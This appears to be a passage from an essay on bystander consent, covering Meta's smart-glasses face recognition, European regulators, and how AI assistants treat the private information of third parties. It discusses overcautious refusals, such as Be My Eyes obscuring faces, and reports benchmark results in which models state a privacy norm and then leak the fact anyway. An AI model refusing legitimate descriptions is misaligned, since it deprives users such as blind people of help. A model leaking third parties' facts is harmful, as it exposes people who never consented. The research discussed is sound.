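Clinic staff at least know who is in the room, but someone wearing camera glasses on a bus can't name most of the people in view, let alone ask for their consent. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market figures showing that shipments of smart glasses without displays more than doubled in 2025.

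On June 4, 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had put the parts of an unreleased face recognition system into the phone app for its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses. According to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026), the app was on more than 50 million phones and contained three AI models for the system, which Meta called NameTag internally. One detected faces, another cropped them, and the third turned them into face templates that the app would compare with a database on the wearer's phone. The app would show a "Person recognised" alert if it found a match. Otherwise, it would crop and index the face and store it on the phone for later processing.

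Core parts of Meta's face-recognition system had been in the app since January, but Meta had not switched the system on, according to *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026). Before the report came out, a Meta spokesman said "the feature does not exist". The company removed nearly all the code on June 5. The spokesman then called the feature exploratory and said Meta had made no final decision about it. Meta didn't say whether it had planned the removal before the report came out.

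Engadget's *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) suggests that NameTag may have been a way for wearers to identify people they had already met. That would be useful to someone who forgets faces, and more so to a blind person who wants to know which friend has just sat down. But even if every friend in the database had agreed to be in it, the app would still have to make a template of each stranger's face to check whether it matched one in the database.

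The friends' consent therefore doesn't make the system consensual. A person who would have refused to be listed still gets scanned so that the app can check whether he is on the list. Meta could have limited the intrusion by deleting each unmatched template immediately. The intrusion would then have been fairly close to a wearer looking around and recognizing no one. Instead, the code that WIRED described kept the strangers' faces.

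### The European statement of October 2026

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on October 13, the GDPR doesn't apply to a person who uses the glasses for a "purely personal or household activity". The Board's examples are sharing a picture with only one friend or relative and using the glasses for private translation. Under this household exemption, a wearer can film a birthday party without needing a legal ground to film each guest.

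The exemption doesn't cover a wearer who posts the video on a public account or films for work or politics. That person becomes a controller and has to inform the people in the video, among other duties. It is less clear whether the exemption covers someone who films strangers all day and shows nobody. The Board cites a 2014 case in which the EU's highest court denied the exemption to a man whose home security camera also covered the public street. A camera worn on the street might lose the exemption for the same reason, but the Board says only that regulators should judge each case on its circumstances. Criminal law and other rules may apply to the wearer whether or not the exemption does.

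The wearer's exemption doesn't extend to the companies. Suppose a wearer looking at a crowded square asks her glasses what building is in front of her. To answer, the company that runs the AI analyzes an image with other people in it. The Board says that such a company may be a controller, alone or jointly with others, if it decides why and how to process the data. If it is a controller, it shouldn't rely on wearers to meet its own duties, such as informing the people in the image. Otter's critics make much the same complaint about leaving the account holder to ask for permission.

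The question in both Ambriz and the European statement is whether a company is more than its customer's tool. Lin looked at what Google was able to do with the calls, while the Board looks at who makes the decisions. The Board's approach gives a better answer for a captioning service that follows its client's instructions and keeps nothing.

*EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board doubts companies could rely on bystanders' consent, which it considers difficult to obtain. The Board also says that a legitimate interest, a legal ground that doesn't need consent, would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for training AI on bystanders' images. Its statement isn't binding and doesn't name any manufacturer.

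National regulators have placed more responsibility on wearers. Poland's regulator, UODO, tells them to get other people's consent before recording or publishing anything that includes them. Hamburg's regulator took apart a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, and PPC Land's *hamburg regulator finds ray ban meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* summarizes its conclusion that wearers, as well as Meta, are legally responsible for getting bystanders' permission. Asking for consent is sensible advice at a dinner table, but on a crowded train it amounts to telling people not to use the camera. That may be the right result, but it would be clearer if regulators said so directly.

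### The case for the laws that already exist

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that new rules for smart glasses are premature. The main point of Ambrose (2026), *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, is that the glasses do little that a phone can't. Anyone can livestream from a phone all day with no warning light. People had similar fears about phone cameras, and about cameras before that. All 50 states have laws about recording conversations, and places with particular needs can make their own rules. New York's courts, for example, forbid visitors to film with any device. A ban would also take the glasses away from blind people who use them to identify objects and avoid hazards.

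Ambrose would rather target misuse. Meta's glasses disable recording if they detect that the light is covered, but black-market accessories can block it undetected. Lawmakers could ban these accessories, as many states ban covers that hide license plates from toll cameras. Ambrose also supports a comprehensive federal privacy law, so he doesn't quite claim that existing US law is sufficient.

The proposal to ban the accessories is good, since people rarely buy a light blocker for an innocent reason. The point about the 50 states is weaker. Most of their laws let wearers secretly record conversations they take part in, and laws about conversations don't generally stop anyone from filming a silent stranger. The comparison with phones is right about what a determined person can do, but it matters less for ordinary encounters. Someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up, and the other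 person can see this and turn away. Glasses look the same whether or not they are filming, apart from the light.

The argument for relying on existing law is stronger in Europe because the GDPR already covers images of strangers. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, has expressed confidence in the current rules but accepts that the glasses need safeguards. Five countries, including France and Germany, have asked for a common EU position. On November 26, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and stop the company from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. They expect a ruling by December 24.

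The rules may also change. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus included an unconditional right to object to AI training. The member states' version would replace it with the GDPR's ordinary right to object, which lets a company continue in some circumstances despite an objection. A stranger on a bus can't use either right until she learns that someone filmed her.

### Whether a light can ask for permission

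Meta's glasses have a small white light that comes on when they take a photo or video. In a study by the German group HateAid, which Soares also reports, 61 percent of adults didn't correctly recognize it as a recording signal, and 65 percent couldn't confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Hamburg's regulator found that the light is often too dim to notice. Some owners have physically disabled it. So most people near the glasses couldn't be consenting by staying, because they don't know they might be recorded. Most of the bystanders Wang and colleagues studied in China didn't think such a light was enough.

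The light also doesn't come on for everything the camera does. Kimery (2026) reports in *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters* that the glasses' AI can analyze the surroundings without turning on the light. A stranger might care more about this analysis than about a vacation photo, even if Meta could say that nothing is being recorded in the ordinary sense. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, notes in *Smart glasses* that people nearby may not realize an AI system will analyze what the glasses collect. Even someone who knows what the light means learns from it only that the camera is on, not whether the picture will stay on the wearer's phone or whether one of Meta's human reviewers might see it.

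Better signals could fix part of this. The EDPB wants them to be reliable and hard to ignore, and suggests bright lights, sounds, notifications on nearby phones or distinctive designs. If every pair of recording glasses chimed, few people would miss it for long. But Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, points out that a person who objects has to walk up to the wearer and ask for the footage to be deleted. Many people would find that awkward or frightening, especially a woman alone on a train with a man filming her.

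A notice can be part of consent when the person understands it, can refuse without losing much, and does something that others can fairly read as a yes. The announcement at the start of a phone call comes close for a caller who could use the website instead. A sign outside a café could come close too, if there are several other cafés on the street and the sign states what the café does with the footage. A chime from a wearable camera on a train doesn't, because the passengers have already boarded and have to get home. The chime alerts them to the filming, so they can cover their faces, and it makes secret filming harder, but their silence afterward gives the wearer no new permission.

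The Dutch data protection authority has advised venue owners to ban camera glasses through their house rules. A café owner can do this without asking each customer, because she may decide what people do in her café and a customer who wanted to be filmed loses very little. She has much less authority to permit the glasses on her customers' behalf. If she permits them, she gives up her own objection to filming on her premises, but customers who didn't see a sign allowing them can still object.

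## How should an AI system treat people who never opted in?

A café owner can ban camera glasses, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone on a street. AI assistants constantly receive information about people who never agreed to it, in the backgrounds of photographs, in forwarded emails and in what users tell them about their families. Because these people can't be asked, the companies that train the models have to decide in advance what an assistant may do with their faces and private information.

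Each of these three requests to an AI assistant involves people who may never have opted in. A blind man asks the assistant in his glasses what is on the street in front of him. A woman uploads a photograph she took on a train and asks who the man by the door is. A manager at Ana's clinic asks an assistant with access to patient notes to find people who might want help with their drinking. The notes include a remark Ana made about her brother, who is a patient at the same clinic.

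### Four possible rules

The **parity view** holds that an AI assistant may do for its user whatever a human helper would be allowed to do. The strongest case for it comes from the needs of people who rely on such help. A sighted friend can tell a blind man what is on the street without asking anyone's permission, so it seems unfair to make his software ask. But the friend will have forgotten most of the street by evening and can't name the strangers on it. Defenders of the view have to decide whether the software must share these limits. The view is fairly cautious if it must, but otherwise it permits much more than anyone ever accepted from the friend.

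**Fresh consent.** Others would require separate permission for each use of a machine. Justice La Forest took this position on secret police recordings, and Poland's regulator gives similar advice to people who wear camera glasses. The rule works well in a consulting room, where everyone present can answer. On a street, it would stop the blind man's assistant from describing anybody. It can also backfire, because the glasses would have to recognize a stranger to respect his refusal the next time he walks past. A register of people who object to face recognition would therefore need a face template for each of them.

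**Contextual norms.** When consent is impossible, Nissenbaum's theory offers a default, which is to ask whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) draws on the theory to assess AI agents. A new practice that breaks an established norm fails if its effects are bad on balance.

Changing norms weaken this approach. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that people can get used to being observed, so a legal system that bases its thresholds on social norms helps normalize surveillance when it ignores small, frequent intrusions. Nissenbaum's comparison of effects gives some protection, since a common practice can still do more harm than good.

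**Prohibition.** The strictest position forbids some uses even when the person agrees. Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, defend it for face surveillance, building on the legal scholar Nancy Kim's work on the limits of consent. They have two main arguments, which we can reconstruct as follows:

1. Valid consent requires some understanding of the risks. Nobody can understand the risks of face surveillance well enough. So nobody can validly consent to it.
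2. Even if a person could validly consent, widespread face surveillance would damage everyone's autonomy and obscurity, meaning how hard it is for others to find or identify them. One person's consent can't release anyone from what they owe to everybody else.

The argument about understanding may also invalidate kinds of consent that are usually accepted. Patients consent to operations whose risks they grasp only roughly, and tissue donors can permit studies that nobody has planned yet. Selinger and Hartzog would have to show that the risks of face surveillance are much harder to understand. They could point out that a surgeon can list the main complications of an operation, while no one can list who might hold a face template in ten years or what they might match it with.

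The argument about other people is stronger. It extends Healey's point that someone who consents gives up only her own complaint. With Meta's NameTag system, for example, the friends' agreement wouldn't have covered the strangers it scanned. But the argument has little force against a phone that unlocks by comparing its owner's face with a single template. Selinger and Hartzog are skeptical of relying on consent even there, though they don't say it is impossible. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog also objects that seemingly benign uses can accustom people to face recognition in general, and he concludes that only a ban would be enough. A ban would make the phone's owner give up something useful because of what other people might later accept.

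### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its *Model Spec*, which describes how it wants its models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the revision explicitly requires "contextual integrity". In OpenAI's example, a user who has told the model that she is pregnant later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. OpenAI also tells its models not to use a remembered fact merely because they have it, and to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred.

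These instructions mostly concern the user's own information, but OpenAI also defines acting with care as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected and to relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the company wants models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. A photograph of a stranger often presents such a situation, since the stranger gives no instructions and the user may not mention him.

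OpenAI ranks its rules, and neither developers nor users can override the top ones, which it calls root-level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the company's explanation of this level now puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information and less on physical harm. Mowshowitz thinks this is a change for the worse. It could be an improvement for someone in the brother's position, because his privacy would no longer depend on what the user wants.

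Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. The pregnancy example does, since hardly anyone thinks a work e-mail should announce a pregnancy the sender hasn't mentioned to her colleagues. We would learn more about what OpenAI wants from a harder example, in which Ana asks the model to write to her mother about a family holiday and the model remembers that Ana's brother drinks. The mother might already know, or might need to know because he will be driving.

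Older parts of OpenAI's rules are stricter than the parity view. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people even when it was available somewhere online, although a human assistant could legally look up much of it. It also listed mass surveillance among the harms that models should never facilitate. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left these "red line" principles unchanged.

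Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, relies more on judgment. It distinguishes the people Claude works for, called principals, from others whose interests Claude should consider. If Ana asks Claude for advice about her brother, only she is a principal. Claude should give weight to what happens to him, but it doesn't act on his behalf. The document includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh when a request could cause harm.

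Askell and Carlsmith are nearly as worried about excessive caution as about harm. They don't want Claude to refuse a reasonable request because of unlikely harms, or to judge a request by its superficial features. If Claude refused to describe a street because there were people on it, it would fail Anthropic's standard.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used firm rules on naming people in pictures. OpenAI trained its first widely available vision model, in 2023, to refuse to identify people, and reported that it refused more than 98 percent of the time. Anthropic told Claude, in instructions published in 2024, to respond as if it were completely face blind. Claude could describe a person's clothes and expression, and could discuss someone the user had named, but it couldn't confirm that the picture showed that person. The rule applied even to celebrities, so Claude had to act as though it didn't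 recognize faces that most viewers would know at once.

The company prefers judgment to blunt rules like this one, but Askell and Carlsmith favor rules where mistakes are very serious, where judgment may be unreliable, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Naming strangers fits the last condition well, because a stalker can say that the woman in the picture is a long-lost cousin and the model can't check.

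### Testing whether an assistant can keep a secret

Models may not follow companies' instructions, so their behavior has to be tested. In a typical test of contextual integrity, researchers write a scenario containing a private fact and ask the model to do a task for which the fact is irrelevant or inappropriate. Then they check whether the fact appears in the model's response.

ConfAIde, which Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues published in 2023, was one of the first tests of how models handle private information. In its easier questions, models judged how sensitive a type of information was, or whether sharing it in a certain setting would be acceptable. In the hardest ones, they had to write up a meeting for someone who shouldn't learn a secret mentioned in it. PrivacyLens, published by Yijia Shao and colleagues in 2024, also tested how models acted. It gave an AI agent access to simulated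 e-mails, calendars and notes, and asked it to send a message or publish a post. Models often said correctly that a fact shouldn't be shared, then shared it when they carried out the task.

A model that never reveals anything would get a perfect score for privacy but be useless. A letter to Ana's health insurer may need her diagnosis, while an e-mail to her boss about the same day off doesn't. Schneier's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* reprints the abstract for CIMemories, a 2025 test designed to measure both revealing too much and revealing too little. Its artificial users each have more than 100 personal attributes, and any attribute may be essential for one task and inappropriate for another. Leading models revealed up to 69 percent of the attributes they should have withheld. Lower rates often came from leaving out information the task needed.

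| Test | Model | Private facts leaked |
|---|---|---|
| ConfAIde, 2023 | ChatGPT | 57% |
| ConfAIde, 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% |
| PrivacyLens, 2024, with an instruction to protect privacy | Llama 3 70B | 39% |
| PrivacyLens, 2024, with an instruction to protect privacy | GPT-4 | 26% |
| CIMemories, 2025, one task | GPT-5 | 0.1% |
| CIMemories, 2025, 40 tasks | GPT-5 | 9.6% |
| CIMemories, 2025, 40 tasks with each prompt run five times | GPT-5 | 25.1% |

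These percentages measure two different things. ConfAIde and PrivacyLens report the share of cases in which the model leaked something. CIMemories reports the share of attributes that leaked at least once, which can only rise as the number of tasks grows.

They rise surprisingly fast, though. If an attribute had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in every task, its chance of leaking at least once in 40 tasks would be 1 − 0.999^40, or about 3.9 percent. GPT-5's figure was more than twice that, presumably because some tasks were much riskier than the first one. So a user who tries an assistant once and sees no leak learns little about what it will reveal over a month of daily use.

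GPT-5 also leaked different attributes when it ran the same prompt again. A person who understood that a brother's drinking doesn't belong in a work e-mail wouldn't mention it in even one draft out of five. Telling the models to be careful about privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

More specific methods have worked better. In 2025 Shouju Wang and colleagues had models list each flow of information in a task and judge whether it was appropriate before writing anything. On PrivacyLens, this reduced leaks from 33 percent to 8 percent for GPT-4o and from 36 percent to 7 percent for DeepSeek-R1, without making the models less helpful. Guangchen Lan and colleagues trained models on about 700 artificial examples, rewarding them for including what a task required and penalizing them for revealing what it didn't. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens,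 which the models hadn't trained on. So the trade-off between leaking and refusing comes at least partly from models' lack of skill, and better training can reduce both.

The companies have since replaced the models in the table, and the newer models may leak much less. But even a low leak rate isn't good enough for an assistant that writes so many messages. According to KIberblick, OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

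CIMemories also tests only how models handle facts about their own user. A user who notices a leak about herself can complain or change her settings. Ana's brother might never see the message that mentions him, so developers are less likely to hear about leaks about other people.

### Can a model know what a setting allows?

One objection to relying on contextual norms is that a model may not have learned them. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on privacy in language models, argues that Nissenbaum's theory is difficult to apply and that researchers have often applied it inadequately. It also warns that a model's answers can change with the wording of a question. If a model answers that a doctor may share a fact, but gives the opposite answer when the question is slightly reworded, the first answer doesn't show that the model has learned a norm.

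Norms also differ between communities, as in Hanin's case of the villager's photograph. If testers treat the majority's opinion as the right answer, a model can get a perfect score and still repeatedly wrong people in the minority.

People face the same difficulty, and we don't usually conclude that they should never repeat anything. A new receptionist at Ana's clinic learns what she may say on the phone, and asks when she isn't sure. OpenAI wants its models to do something similar by stating an assumption or asking the user when a matter is unclear or sensitive. This helps when the information is about the user, but less when it is about someone else, because the model would be asking the wrong person. Wearers of camera glasses in China thought recording was more acceptable than bystanders did, and Ana may likewise be a poor judge of what her brother would mind.

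The test results suggest that ignorance of norms isn't the main problem, since some models state the norm correctly and then act against it. They fail more like a discreet person who gets careless when busy, and checking each disclosure before acting helps both. When a model can't tell what the norm is, it is usually better to err by withholding a fact about an absent person, because the user can always add it. There are exceptions, such as the fact that a brother is drunk and about to drive the children home.

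### Describing a street to a blind user

The four rules give different answers to the three requests:

| Request | Parity view | Fresh consent | Contextual norms | Prohibition of face surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a street to a blind user | Yes, including faces | Only if it leaves out the people | Yes, if the glasses keep nothing | Yes, though perhaps not faces |
| Name a stranger in a photograph | Only if an ordinary helper would recognize him | No | Depends on who he is and where he was | Not from his face |
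| Use Ana's remark to find and contact her brother | No, since the clinic's staff may not | Only if both of them agree | No | Doesn't apply |

One dispute over this question involved Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by live video. In 2023, it began testing an AI version built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Jonathan Mosen, a blind man who ran an employment agency in New Zealand, used it for tasks such as telling apart the dispensers in a hotel bathroom. Then the app stopped describing people's faces and notified him that it had obscured them for privacy. Mosen told The New York Times that he should have the same access to this information as a sighted person.

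OpenAI worried about laws in places such as Illinois and Europe that require consent for some uses of people's faces. It also feared that the model's descriptions would include things they shouldn't, such as claims about someone's gender or emotional state. Be My Eyes users replied that they wanted to know what their friends and the people around them looked like, and that any sighted person nearby could see this. Later that year, OpenAI said that it and Be My Eyes had begun developing ways to describe faces without naming anyone.

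That seems the right compromise. The parity view is strongest here, because the program replaces a volunteer who was already describing faces over the same camera. If people on the street had no grounds to complain about the volunteer, they seem to have none against a program that stores nothing and tells the blind man no more than the volunteer did. OpenAI's worry about emotions has some basis, since software is poor at reading them from faces. But the program can describe a woman as frowning without claiming that she is angry, and the blind man can guess how she feels, as a sighted person would.

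Selinger and Hartzog would be more reluctant. They extend their skepticism about consent to face "characterization", software that estimates things like a person's age or mood. Hartzog's argument about normalization also applies, since sympathetic uses do the most to make a technology seem acceptable. But acting on that argument would deprive blind people of a description of what everyone else can see, in order to prevent surveillance that others might carry out. A ban on matching faces with names would prevent most of that surveillance and let blind people keep the description.

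The answer changes if we alter the facts of the request, even slightly:

- *Identification.* The glasses tell the blind man the name of each person who passes. A sighted friend could name only the people she knew, so the parity view no longer supports the request.
- *Retention.* The glasses keep the video for a month. A description that nobody would mind becomes a record that someone else can search.
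- *New inference.* The assistant adds that a man across the road walks as though he has Parkinson's disease. A neurologist might notice this too, but by the norms of her profession she wouldn't announce it to strangers.
- *New recipient.* The images go to the company's reviewers or to the police. The people on the street accepted at most that others on the street might see them.
- *Consequences.* A shop uses the same software to tell its guards whom to keep out.

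The last change matters even if nobody looks at the pictures, for example if an insurer's software raises Ana's premium. A rule requiring fresh consent treats all these versions alike, because the people on the street agreed to none of them. That is a good reason not to use the rule there, since most people would care about the differences between the versions.

### Naming a stranger

On the parity view, the woman with the train photograph gets little help identifying the man by the door, because a friend looking at the picture wouldn't know him either. A friend might recognize the president of France, so a consistent defender of the view would let the assistant name the president and would regard Claude's "face blind" instructions as overcautious. But the defender can't appeal to what a detective could find out after weeks of work, because the woman has permission only to look, not to investigate.

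An approach based on contextual norms also distinguishes between people. A politician giving a speech expects newspapers to print his name under his picture, while a man on a train expects other passengers to see him and forget him. But the model often can't distinguish between these situations. Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same request and choosing the response that would be best overall. Most people who ask about a man on a train are probably curious and would lose little from a refusal. A few want to follow him home, and identifying him for them would do him serious harm. The name might also be wrong, in which case the person asking could accuse someone who was never on the train.

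Journalists have the best case for an exception. Suppose a video shows a soldier beating a prisoner, and a reporter wants to identify the soldier. He would refuse consent, but his refusal shouldn't count for much. There can be equally good safety reasons, such as finding a missing child or an important witness like the one in the Florida crash case.

These cases show that a total ban on naming people would sometimes protect the wrong person, but not that a general-purpose assistant should name people for anyone who asks. A newspaper has editors who can check the reporter's reasons and take responsibility for a mistake, and a court can decide whether the police may search for a witness. A company could offer face search only to organizations with safeguards like these. Selinger and Hartzog would object that the database must exist before anyone can search it responsibly, and that everyone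 in it bears the risk. That objection is hard to answer if the database covers the whole public. It is weaker if the reporter already suspects a particular officer and wants to compare two photographs, because that comparison needs no database.

A rule about faces also leaves a model free to identify people in other ways. If the man's jacket has a small company's logo and a station name is visible through the window, an agent with web access might find him on the company's staff page. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified people by name without seeing any faces. To protect the man on the train, a developer has to tell the model not to identify him by any method, not just by comparing faces. Reading out a name tag he wears for everyone to see is different, and a blind passenger could reasonably ask for that.

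### Reusing Ana's remark

The clinic manager means well, and the brother might benefit from help. But a receptionist who read Ana's notes couldn't use them to call another patient about his drinking, so the parity view doesn't allow the assistant to do it either. The parity view gives a machine no more freedom than a person has, and people who work in medicine have strict duties of confidentiality, so the view is less permissive here than people often assume.

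Fresh consent would require the clinic to ask both Ana and her brother, and it can't ask him without betraying her confidence. On the contextual approach, it matters that Ana made the remark in confidence, as part of her own family history, and that the manager would be using it for somebody else's treatment. We can still ask whether this would serve the purposes of health care. It might help her brother, but patients would learn that what they say about their relatives can lead to a phone call, and they would probably say less.

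Other uses of the same remark are much easier to accept. If Ana's doctor asks the assistant to summarize her family history before a liver test, her brother's drinking is relevant to her care, and she has already told the doctor about it. If the clinic counts how many patients mention a relative's drinking and reports only the total, nobody learns anything about him. If a social worker asks the assistant whether anyone in the family could look after Ana's children, the remark may be relevant to their safety, but a professional should decide whether to disclose it, since a professional can find out more and the family can hold that person responsible.

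Training a new AI product on the remark is the most interesting case for the parity view. The trainee sat in to learn, and she will use what she learned from Ana with other patients for the rest of her career. Nobody thinks she needs permission each time. A supplier could argue that its model would only be learning in the same way.

The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but Ana's agreement to help train a doctor is poor evidence that she agreed to help build a product. The trainee also has a duty to keep her patients' identities confidential and can usually be trusted to leave out names, whereas a model may have memorized the passage. NHS England avoids the question by excluding such training from its guidance on scribes. This works much like a prohibition, because a clinic following the guidance can't get around the exclusion by asking Ana to sign a form.

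Register and colleagues mention early evidence that people may tell conversational AI systems more than they would tell another person. If so, assistants will accumulate remarks like Ana's about people who have never used them. KIberblick advises companies not to put other people's personal data into a model's memory at all. This would be too strict for a family that wants help coping with a relative's drinking, because the assistant would have to forget the problem after every conversation. The assistant could instead keep Ana's remark but use it only when she asks for that help, and leave her brother out of other conversations unless she brings him up.
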